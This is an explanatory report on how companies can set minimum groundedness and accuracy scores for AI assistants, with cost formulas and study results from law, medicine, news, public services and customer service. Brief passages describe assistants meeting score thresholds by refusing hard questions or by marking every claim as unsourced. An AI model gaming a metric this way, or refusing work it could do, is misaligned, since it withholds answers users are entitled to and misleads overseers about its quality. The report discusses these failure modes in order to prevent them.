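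The medical results show a much larger difference. On questions drawn from research abstracts, GPT-4.1 rated 92.4% of the claims from the model Med42 as supported, but only 69.2% of those from Meditron3. Sources contradicted 5.2% of Med42's claims and 3.3% of Meditron3's, so Meditron3 would score better if only contradictions counted. The order was the same with GPT-4o as the judge. The size of the gap is less certain, because another table by Ji and colleagues gives Meditron3 a support rate of 29.1%.

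### Choosing a rule for the purpose

| What the team wants to know | Suitable rule | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant keep to its documents? | Strict groundedness | Coverage |
| Can readers check the claims that matter? | Leaving out claims that need no source | The number and kinds of exempt claims |
| What does it add when the documents run out? | The two-step check | True, false and undecidable additions |
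| Does it conflict with a reference that is necessarily incomplete? | Failing only contradicted claims | Coverage, and support where possible |
| Are the assistant and its documents both reliable? | Requiring support and truth | The cause of each failure |

A company can use more than one rule. LatticeFlow AI regards correct knowledge from training as potentially acceptable in general, but another of its tests, *RAG Faithfulness (Critical Information)*, applies strict groundedness to questions where a wrong answer carries legal, financial or safety risks.

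If the team records whether each claim is supported and whether it is true, along with any exemptions, it can calculate all five scores without running the test again. It should still choose the rule for its minimum score in advance, or it may be tempted to pick a rule that its assistant passes.

### What the assistant can do instead

An assistant can often deal with an unsourced claim before the user sees it, for example by looking for a source. A developer guide from the technology company Gloo recommends that when an answer fails its support check, the assistant widen the search and try once more, then plainly decline to answer if it fails again. The check should use the full document where possible, because a short excerpt may leave out the sentence that supports the claim. The new search should be for the subject, such as "alcohol expenses", because a search for the claim itself, such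 as "company never covers alcohol", is more likely to find pages that agree with it.

If the search finds nothing, the assistant can mark the claim as unsourced, as in "The travel policy doesn't mention this, but France uses the euro." The team can then count marked claims separately and fail only the unmarked ones, so a useful warning doesn't lower the score. The team still has to check whether marked claims are true and limit how many are false, or the assistant could avoid failures by marking everything. Mohammadi is stricter and counts a guess as a claim even when it follows "I don't know."

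If a question is about a company rule that only the documents could confirm, and they don't cover it, the assistant should usually say so and suggest whom to ask. A simple instruction can make this much more common. Mohammadi told two models to answer only from the supplied material and to say when it didn't cover part of a question. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the share of uncovered parts in which the models made a claim anyway fell from 71% to zero for Haiku and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger judge found slightly more such claims but a similar drop. The instruction worked far better here than in Miao and colleagues' company cases, so a team should test it on its own documents. It also made Llama too cautious at times, and the model withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain.

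## How to derive a minimum score from the cost of errors

An assistant should decline often enough to avoid misinforming people, but not so often that it becomes a nuisance. The right balance depends on the cost of a wrong answer, which a company can use to calculate two numbers.

The minimum score applies to the whole system. A company tests its assistant and releases it, or keeps it in service, only if it scores at least, say, 95%. The answer cut-off is used while the system is running. A judge or the model itself rates each answer, and the assistant withholds or flags any answer rated below the cut-off. People can easily confuse the two because both often appear as decimals between 0 and 1. But a cut-off of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the answers are grounded, and an assistant with that cut-off might have to meet a minimum score of 95%.

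### The numbers in current products

Several suppliers document settings of this kind, including Microsoft in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, AWS in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* (for Amazon Bedrock), and Google Cloud in *Data store tool settings*.

| Setting | Scale | Number | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, groundedness evaluator | 1 to 5 | 3 by default | The answer fails the test |
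| AWS, Bedrock grounding check | 0 to 0.99 | 0.7 suggested for some uses | The user sees a standard message instead of the answer |
| Google Cloud, generated answers | 1 to 5 | The customer chooses | The user sees only snippets from the sources |
| Google Cloud, Dialogflow CX | Five levels, from very low to very high | The customer chooses | The assistant doesn't return the answer |

Microsoft's score of 3 is a pass mark for answers in a test, so it doesn't block anything by itself. The other three are cut-offs for a running system. Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingSpec* also has a default of 0.6, but that number determines whether a claim gets a citation.

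None of these suppliers explains how it chose its number. Microsoft uses the same default of 3 for groundedness, relevance and completeness, although an irrelevant answer and an invented one do different kinds of damage. AWS calls 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" for conversational uses in the newer of its two versions. It warns that the same answer can get different scores in the two versions, and advises customers who switch to test their cut-offs on their own data. Google tells Dialogflow customers to pick the lowest level they are comfortable with. *Pipeline Evaluation*, from the German company deepset, explains that the company's tool has no built-in pass mark, and that 0.7 may be fine for an internal assistant but too low for one that serves customers. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to work out the right number.

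### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and declining to answer is worth nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it is worth p·b − (1 − p)·c on average. That is more than zero only if:

p > c / (b + c)

If a right answer about expenses saves a company £4 of staff time and a wrong one costs it £36 in rejected claims and corrections, the cut-off is 36/40, or 90%. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so £40 and £360 would give the same result.

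*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule, but starts with the cut-off and sets the penalty to match. The paper argues that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes that each question should state a confidence level t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the formula above gives a cut-off of t, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above t.

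| Cost of a wrong answer, if a right one is worth 1 | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 goes with a confidence of about 67%.)

The AA-Omniscience index rewards a right answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. That threshold is too low for a nurse who asks about a dose, because she loses far more from a wrong answer than she gains from a right one, though it may be fair in a quiz.

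Kalai and colleagues consider it "impractical" to match the penalty to real harms, because these differ between questions, applications and groups of users. They are writing about benchmarks shared by all developers. A company with one assistant and a known group of users can match the penalty to harms much more easily, and a rough estimate of c/b is enough to show whether its cut-off should be nearer to 75% or 99%.

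Declining to answer is rarely worth exactly nothing. If it is worth a, the cut-off becomes (c + a)/(b + c). Google's fallback to snippets makes a positive, because a user who gets no answer still gets something to read. A good fallback raises the cut-off, which makes the assistant more cautious. If the snippets are worth £2 in the expenses example, the cut-off rises from 90% to 95%. If declining costs the company £10, because the employee has to ring the finance team and wait, a is −10 and the cut-off falls to 65%.

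### Turning a probability into a setting

The formula gives a probability, whereas the products give ratings. A rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that an answer is 60% likely to be right. To connect the two, a team can have people mark a sample of answers and count how many are right at each rating. An invented sample of 1,000 answers, with the £4 and £36 from above, might look like this:

| Rating | Answers | Right | Average gain or loss per answer |
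|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 97% | £2.80 |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | £0.40 |
| 3 | 100 | 75% | −£6.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 50% | −£16.00 |
| 1 | 40 | 25% | −£26.00 |

The best minimum score here is 4, which gives a total gain of £1,760. Lowering it to 3 would reduce the gain to £1,160, because answers rated exactly 3 are right only 75% of the time, below the 90% cut-off, and lose money on average. A team that checked only the overall average could miss this, because 93% of all answers rated 3 or higher are right.

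A team could instead put Kalai and colleagues' instruction in the prompt and let the model decide when it is confident enough to answer. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do this reliably, and suggest checking by comparing accuracy and error rates at several values of the confidence threshold t. If a model told to answer only above 90% confidence is right in only 80% of the answers it gives, the team can't rely on its judgement.

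### From tolerated harms to a minimum score

The cut-off protects users from individual doubtful answers, but some wrong answers will get high ratings and reach them anyway. The minimum score limits how many do. Suppose an assistant gives N answers in a period and G is the share without a fault. Of the faulty answers, a share s would cause harm if the user believed them, and users catch a share d before acting on them. The expected number of harms is then:

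N · (1 − G) · s · (1 − d)

If the company tolerates at most H harms in the period, the score has to be at least:

G = 1 − H / (N · s · (1 − d))

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and the company tolerates five harms in that time. If 10% of faulty answers are harmful and users catch half of the harmful ones, the minimum score is 1 − 5/500, or 99%. That allows 100 faulty answers, of which ten are harmful and users miss five. If only 2% of faulty answers are harmful and users catch 90% of those, the minimum is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. That allows 2,500 faulty answers, of which 50 are harmful and users miss five. Two companies with the same tolerance for harm can therefore need very different minimum scores.

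G is the true share of fault-free answers, so the company still has to work out what score its judge would give an assistant at that level. G is also measured over whole answers, so a minimum for single claims would usually have to be higher.

The minimum score also rises with use. At 100,000 answers a month, keeping to the same limit of five harms means a minimum of 99.9% in the first case and 97.5% in the second. In a pilot with 100 answers, the minimum in the first case is zero, because the company would expect only five harms even if every answer were faulty. A pilot without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is good enough for everyone. The company could instead limit the number of harms per 10,000 answers, which would keep the minimum constant, but it would then accept more harm as the service grew.

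### Counting harms

The formula treats all harms as equal, but they seldom are. In the travel-policy example, giving the wrong meal limit does much less damage than sending the form to the wrong person. A company can account for this by replacing H with a budget in pounds and weighting each kind of fault by its average cost. This works for lost expenses, but it is much less convincing for injuries and deaths, because few people would accept that one death equals some number of late payments. It is better to keep the most serious harms out of the sum and give them a separate rule.

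The share s is also hard to measure. Somebody has to read a sample of faulty answers and judge which ones would have led to harm. If they find two harmful answers among 100 faulty ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers, the company tolerates five harms and users catch 90% of the errors, the minimum could be as high as 93%, or the company might not need one. Reading 1,000 faulty answers would narrow the range, but a good assistant may take months to produce that many. In the meantime, the company should use a value of s near the top of the range.

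H is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, so it can't come from a measurement. Whoever has to answer for the harm, such as the head of finance or a hospital's medical director, should set H before seeing the assistant's score.

### How often users catch mistakes

The 75% minimum depends on users catching nine out of ten mistakes. Surveys can make this seem realistic because most users report checking AI answers at least sometimes. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. In another survey, *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they cross-checked AI output against outside sources.

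Browsing records suggest that people check sources much less often than the surveys imply. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. This is consistent with the surveys, because a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully report checking sometimes. Many searches are trivial, so people probably check a company's assistant more often than this when money is at stake.

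In two small experiments, people checked references more often, but still in a minority of cases. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even with that instruction, the students' highest click rate on references was about 12%, for ChatGPT. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 24 people checked an answer's single citation and 72 did not.

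The share of people who check a source can also differ from the share who catch the mistake, because some people spot it from their own knowledge and others open the source and miss it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides a direct estimate of the catch rate. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine and disagreeing in four. That is a catch rate of 31%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 61%.

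The next table shows how the minimum changes with the catch rate, again for 10,000 answers and five tolerated harms.

| Share of mistakes users catch | Minimum if 10% of faults are harmful | Minimum if 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 75.0% |

A company that doesn't know what share of faults its users catch can assume they catch none. If they actually catch half, its limit on faults will be only twice as strict as necessary. Assuming users catch 90% when they catch 30% would lead to seven times as many harms as the company meant to tolerate.

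The formula also assumes a steady catch rate, but checking varied widely between people in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In the study, 199 people were given six hard questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and a browser extension recorded which websites they visited. On every question, 82 people looked at websites other than AI tools, while 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no clear effect on whether people checked, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. An average catch rate gives the right total number of harms, but the harms fall mostly on people who never check, who may also know least about the subject.

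Visiting ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate in this experiment, although people who tended to consult other AI tools did better. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, so a web search would probably help more with a typical question. People who agree to install a tracking extension may also be unusual. Still, a link to a source doesn't guarantee that users will find the mistake.

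If users check answers less as they come to trust the assistant, improving it may lower the share of mistakes they catch. Suppose the score rises from 95% to 98% and users, after months of good answers, go from catching half the mistakes to catching none. If 2% of uncaught mistakes cause harm, harms fall only from five to four per 10,000 answers, even though the assistant makes 60% fewer mistakes.

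Showing users a confidence rating may not help much. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and sources slightly changed how people saw a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. Some of the people they interviewed thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If users read a label this way, the catch rate would fall.

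### Mistakes that come together

An assistant that exactly meets its minimum will cause an average of five harms a month, but the number will vary from month to month. Whether errors are independent affects how much it varies, but not the average. If harms are rare and independent, the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, and more than five will occur in about 38% of months. To keep such months to at most 5%, a company has to aim for an average of about 2.6 harms a month, which raises the two minimums from 99% to 99.5% and from 75% to 87%.

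Mistakes by a knowledge assistant often share a cause, which makes bad months much worse. If an outdated page leads 50 people to miss a deadline once in ten months, and nothing else goes wrong, the average is still five harms a month. But no minimum score would have prepared the company for the bad month. The company needs a separate check on the answers that many people receive. The team can list the 100 most common questions, have the responsible department verify the answers, and repeat the check whenever a rule changes.

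### Harm that groundedness doesn't measure

Many companies have a groundedness score and could use it as G, but the formula would then miss every harm that comes from errors in the documents. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 answers faithfully repeat something outdated, and 10% of those are harmful. Users who click on the link will see the same outdated rule, so they will catch hardly any of these errors. An assistant with perfect groundedness would then cause ten harms a month, twice the tolerated number. A fully grounded answer can also do harm by omitting an important exception.

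Strict groundedness also counts true but unsourced claims as faults. Most of these claims are harmless, so counting them lowers s, and a team that changes its scoring rule has to estimate s again.

The best score for this purpose counts an answer as faulty if it is wrong or leaves out an essential fact. If checking every answer for truth is too expensive, the company can check a sample to estimate the harms that come from its documents, subtract them from H, and use the remainder to set the groundedness minimum. In the example, nothing would remain, so the company would have to fix its documents before any groundedness score could be high enough.

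### Other ways to set the minimum

Many companies will find it more natural to require that the assistant be at least as good as the people who answer the questions now. This avoids having to estimate s and d, and the resulting minimum is easy to defend to a board. The company can give staff and the assistant the same questions and have someone mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. But an equally accurate assistant can still do more harm if it answers more questions. If staff answer 2,000 questions a month and get 6% wrong, they give 120 wrong answers, while an assistant with the same error rate that attracts 10,000 questions gives 600. Some of the people asking the extra 8,000 questions would otherwise have guessed, so the 480 additional wrong answers probably overstate the added harm. Staff can also notice that a caller sounds confused and ask another question, and a test on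 written answers won't measure that. If the present service is poor, matching it is a low standard.

Examiners face a similar problem when they decide what mark shows that a doctor is safe to practise. They often use the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The average of all the estimates becomes the pass mark. For a company assistant, a panel of payroll officers might estimate 99% for a question about receipts and 80% for one about a trip that spans two tax years. If the test had equal numbers of each kind, the minimum score would be 89.5%.

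The method makes experts look at every question, and their disagreements often reveal which ones are unclear or dangerous. It also adjusts the pass mark to the difficulty of the test, which a fixed 95% doesn't. However, nobody has much experience of borderline assistants, whereas experienced examiners have met many borderline candidates. An assistant may explain a complicated rule well but get a simple date wrong, so the experts' sense of what is difficult may mislead them. The pass mark is also an average, so an assistant can offset a dangerous mistake by doing well on easy questions. A panel could be more useful for estimating s, because its members know what happens to people who follow bad advice.

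A third approach is to list the errors that must never happen, such as a hospital's assistant giving a dose above the safe maximum, or a benefits office's assistant giving a deadline later than the real one. One such error in testing stops the release, however high the average score is. This approach suits grave harms, for which H is zero, because the formula would then require a score of 100%. That would rule out even errors that hardly matter, and no system would pass.

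A zero-tolerance rule covers only the errors that somebody thought of, and a test that finds none of them can't prove that their true rate is zero. The rule can also make developers so nervous that they block a whole subject. It works better when the company also changes the design, for example by having the assistant display the official dosing table instead of writing the dose itself. The three methods can be used with the formula or instead of it. For example, a company might use the formula for ordinary faults, compare the resulting number of harms with that of its present service, and keep a short list of errors that stop a release.

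### Meeting the minimum by refusing hard questions

A common objection to minimum scores is that developers can meet them by making the assistant refuse difficult questions. In the earlier example, the expenses assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions with the setting at 4, and 95.5% of its answers are right. If the company requires 97%, the developers can raise the setting to 5, and the assistant passes by answering only 600 questions, with 97% right. But it now refuses 182 questions that it would have answered correctly at the lower setting, and its value to the company falls from £1,760 to £1,680.

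A separate minimum for coverage prevents this, and the company can derive it from costs too. If the finance team has time to handle at most 250 declined questions in every 1,000, coverage has to be at least 75%. The setting of 5 gives only 60% coverage, and the setting of 4 fails the accuracy test. No setting passes both tests, so the developers have to improve the assistant or its documents.

But raising the setting to 5 also cuts wrong answers from 36 to 18. If each wrong answer could injure somebody, the company should accept the lower coverage and hire more people to take the calls. Refusing to answer helps less if users then turn to a general chatbot, whose mistakes won't appear in the company's figures.

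Coverage should also be measured separately for each type of user, because hard questions tend to come from people in unusual situations. An assistant could reach 80% coverage overall while answering nearly every question about ordinary business trips but almost none from the few employees who live in one country and work in another, who probably need the help most.

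## Minimum scores for particular uses

The minimum score for a use depends on what share of faulty answers would do harm and what share of those harmful answers users catch. Both shares vary widely between uses. A wrong dose may kill a patient, while a wrong meal allowance costs an employee a little money. Researchers have measured error rates in law, medicine, news and public services, and to a lesser extent in company assistants, but nobody appears to have published a minimum score for any of these uses.

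### Legal research and drafting

Clients bear most of the harm from bad legal research, because they may lose a case or miss a deadline. Their lawyers are supposed to check every authority before relying on it, but some don't. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the research tools that the big legal publishers were selling in 2024. They used about 200 questions, some with a false premise. An answer counted as accurate only if it was right and properly sourced, and as a hallucination if it was wrong or its cited source didn't support it. Refusals and right answers without a source fell into a third category, incomplete.

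Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. But Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of them accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20%. A firm that limited only hallucinations would have rated those two products equally. The products have changed since, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. In the more recent HalluHard test, which used deliberately obscure questions, about a third of the legal claims failed even when the models could search the web.

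Newer tests cover longer pieces of work. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, created the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which a model gets a client's documents and has to produce something like a memo. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes one task about a fictional $458 million takeover. The model has to search eight contracts and some related papers for every clause that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk, and draft a memo for the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 marking criteria, which Harvey modelled on how partners and clients scrutinise such work.

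All-or-nothing marking catches omissions, but a memo can meet every criterion and still contain a made-up claim that no criterion covers. The current version run by Artificial Analysis, described in its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, therefore also checks the work against the client's documents and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor ones are counted separately and don't affect the score. Three judge models from different companies mark 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law.

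| Model, at its highest setting | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Meta's Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but it made more than one material hallucination per task and scored less than half as high as Astra for Law. A firm that chose by the criteria alone would have picked the model whose memos were most likely to mislead a client.

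A model that meets 94% of 57 criteria misses about three of them, and a lawyer who knows the subject might add the missing points in an hour, so the top score of 20.8% doesn't mean that four-fifths of the work was useless. The hallucination count is more encouraging. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or three or four in the whole test, so about 97% of its documents had none. But the test is small, and the true share of documents with a material hallucination could be as high as 8%. The judges will also have missed some hallucinations.

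The evidence therefore supports a higher minimum score for avoiding hallucination than for completeness. A firm can reasonably require that 95% to 97% of documents contain no material hallucination, because the best systems seem to meet that standard. If it also required 95% of documents to be complete, it would reject every system on the list, so for now its lawyers have to treat these documents as incomplete drafts.

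In legal research, a claim should pass only if it is both supported by a source and true. LAB-AA checks the work against the client's papers, which is enough for a contract review but wouldn't show that a higher court had overruled a case the memo relied on. A true statement of law should still fail if the assistant cites no authority for it, because a lawyer can't use it without one. The minimum score also has to be set for a specific version of the test. Vals AI, another testing company, runs Harvey's benchmark on private tasks and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis or with its own earlier version.

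### Medical answers and clinical notes

The harm from a bad medical answer falls on the patient. In a hospital, a doctor or nurse can check the answer first, but a patient who asks at home usually has no one to do that.

In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues introduced SourceCheckup, an automated check of whether medical answers match the sources they cite. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The check agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers had at least one statement that the sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers weren't fully supported.

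Those rates measure groundedness, so they include true statements that had the wrong link. They show that a patient couldn't have confirmed the answer by clicking on the sources, but they don't measure how many answers were dangerous.

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in clinical notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They found that 1.47% of these sentences were hallucinated, and that 3.45% of the transcript sentences contained something the notes should have included but didn't. They rated errors as major if, left uncorrected, they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This applied to 44% of the hallucinations and about 17% of the omissions.

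A hospital that accepts notes in which 98.5% of sentences are sound may still get many notes with a major hallucination. In the notes tested, about 0.65% of sentences contained one, so if errors are independent, roughly 18% of 30-sentence notes would have at least one. Omissions were less likely to be major, but they were so much more common that there were about 286 major omissions, compared with 84 major hallucinations. The averages cover 18 set-ups, including early prompts that the team later improved, so a finished product should do better.

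*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) also found that roughly three-quarters of models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or a referral. It tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which family doctors had asked specialists for advice, and specialists rated how much harm each possible recommendation would do. The worst models made severely harmful errors in about 22% of cases. The best models were safer than the generalist doctors who took the same cases, which matters to a hospital that wants its assistant to be at least as good as the present service. The assistant's work would still need checking because, unlike a doctor on the ward, it can't examine the patient.

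These results support scoring errors by severity and giving omissions their own limit. The scoring rule for notes about a patient should be strict groundedness. Most patients may have no penicillin allergy, but only the record or the patient can show that this patient has none. Answers to general medical questions need to be both supported by a source and true, because guidelines go out of date. A safety warning that the model adds from its training should get a second check and a clear label.

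A hospital could adopt the 99% minimum from the earlier example, which would allow five harms in 10,000 answers. GPT-4o with web search fell far short of that even when scored only on support. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would probably still have to limit its assistant to a few well-documented subjects and have it display doses from an official table.

### News

Errors in news answers harm readers, the people in the story, and the publisher credited with a claim it never made. Readers seldom check the answers against their sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a finding that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, and people tend to overstate how often they check.

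The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and how well the answers separated opinion from fact and avoided adding a slant.

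| | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

Gemini accounted for much of the total, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 34%. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers to its questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one. The evaluators worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they had relevant expertise but also an interest in the results.

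The share of answers that pass depends heavily on the scoring rule. About 80% of the answers had no significant accuracy problem, but only 69% had no significant sourcing problem, and the sourcing figure includes answers that gave no source. An accurate answer with a useless link would pass a rule based on accuracy but fail one based on sourcing.

Sourcing deserves the stricter rule in news, because readers judge a claim partly by who reported it. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical segment from the broadcaster as evidence. It linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Satire would have been a bad source for a factual claim even with the right link, so an editor also has to decide which items the assistant may use.

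Error rates also depended on the subject. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, versus 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With a single minimum score, an assistant could make up for failures on breaking news by doing well on easy questions, so a publisher should score fast-moving stories separately and require the assistant to decline when its sources are too old. Across all 3,113 answers, including extra questions on local issues, the assistants declined only 17 times.

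No later study seems to have repeated the design. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures, and reported that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's latest survey used chatbots for news. The daily questions Full Fact asked in 2026 don't give a comparable error rate. The assistants have changed several times since the EBU tested them.

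A publisher's own assistant should be able to do better than these general assistants, because it searches a smaller archive that editors have already approved. If readers catch no errors and 2% of faulty answers do real harm, a limit of ten harmful answers in 10,000 allows 500 faulty ones, so the minimum accuracy is 95%. At the accuracy the EBU measured, 2,000 of the 10,000 answers would be faulty and 40 would do harm.

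### Public services

A person who gets a wrong answer about tax or benefits can lose money or pay a penalty, and the government that gave the answer may not compensate them. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, reminds readers in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that taxpayers are responsible for following the tax rules even if they relied on GOV.UK Chat.

Users are also responsible for checking the answers. DSIT records that every answer comes with links and a reminder to check. A reminder might not be enough. In the first trial, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

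The published accuracy figures are hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the accuracy of the November 2023 version at 80%, while the Government Digital Service gives 76% as its earliest benchmark and 90% as its latest. The 80% and 76% figures presumably come from different tests or marking rules. The team also reports that the assistant answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answers, then out of 100 questions within its scope, it answers about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered.

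None of the published evaluations gives a target, and the team's six quality criteria include no numbers. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2026 how the government would ensure that answers were reliable, Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described user testing, independent evaluation and safeguards, but gave no required score. The closest thing to a standard is the 2024 report's judgement that the first version was not accurate enough for GOV.UK.

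The government also publishes no minimum for its chatbot for exporters and small firms, which the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) tried with about 5,000 users in autumn 2025. DBT's *AI Chatbot*, a record published in July 2026, says that experts compared claims with the source material and that automated checks measured how many words an answer shared with its source, but it gives no results. Shared words are a weak test of support, because an answer that drops the "not" from a rule still shares nearly all its words with the source.

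LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat on common tax questions in May 2026. It found a lower accuracy than 90%, but published no rate and described its sample as much smaller. Its examples are more useful than a rate would be, because they show what the errors could do:

- **A gift of a house.** Asked whether somebody who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the assistant answered that they don't. In fact, the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill.
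- **A winter fuel payment.** Somebody with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay the money, and the assistant answered no. That is right only if their total income, including any savings or rent, is no more than £35,000. The assistant did mention the threshold further down, but many people would stop reading at "no".

A groundedness score could easily miss both faults. The second answer contained the condition, so a marker who compared each claim with the guidance might pass most of it. The scoring rule for public services should require claims to be both supported and true, and should fail any answer that leaves out a condition that could change the result for the person asking. It should also require the condition to come before or beside the answer it limits.

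If 5% of faulty answers do harm and users catch none, keeping to a limit of ten harms in 10,000 answers requires a minimum score of 98%. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is well below that. But its markers fail an answer for covering only part of a question, and many of those partial answers probably do no harm. At 90%, the service would stay within the limit if no more than one faulty answer in 100 were harmful. The Government Digital Service could check whether this is the case by having tax and benefits advisers read a few hundred of its failed answers, and could publish what they find.

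An outside body could also set a common standard if departments used the same test. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) notes that no standard test existed for the questions people ask their government and offers one based on GOV.UK.

### Customer service and internal company search

A company may have to compensate a customer who loses money because its assistant misinformed them. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

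The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot, so even the most lenient scoring rule, which fails only contradicted claims, would have caught the error. Strict groundedness is a better choice for answers about company policy, because the documents may not mention the subject of an invented policy. Common knowledge can be exempt from the strict rule.

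Companies rarely publish how often their assistants are wrong. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (2024) describes DoorDash's assistant for its delivery drivers, which searches help articles and uses a second system to check each answer against them before the driver sees it. DoorDash reports that this cut hallucinations by 90% and serious breaches of its rules by 99%. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether the result is good. A 90% cut leaves hallucinations in 2% of answers if the original rate was 20%, but in 0.5% if it was 5%.

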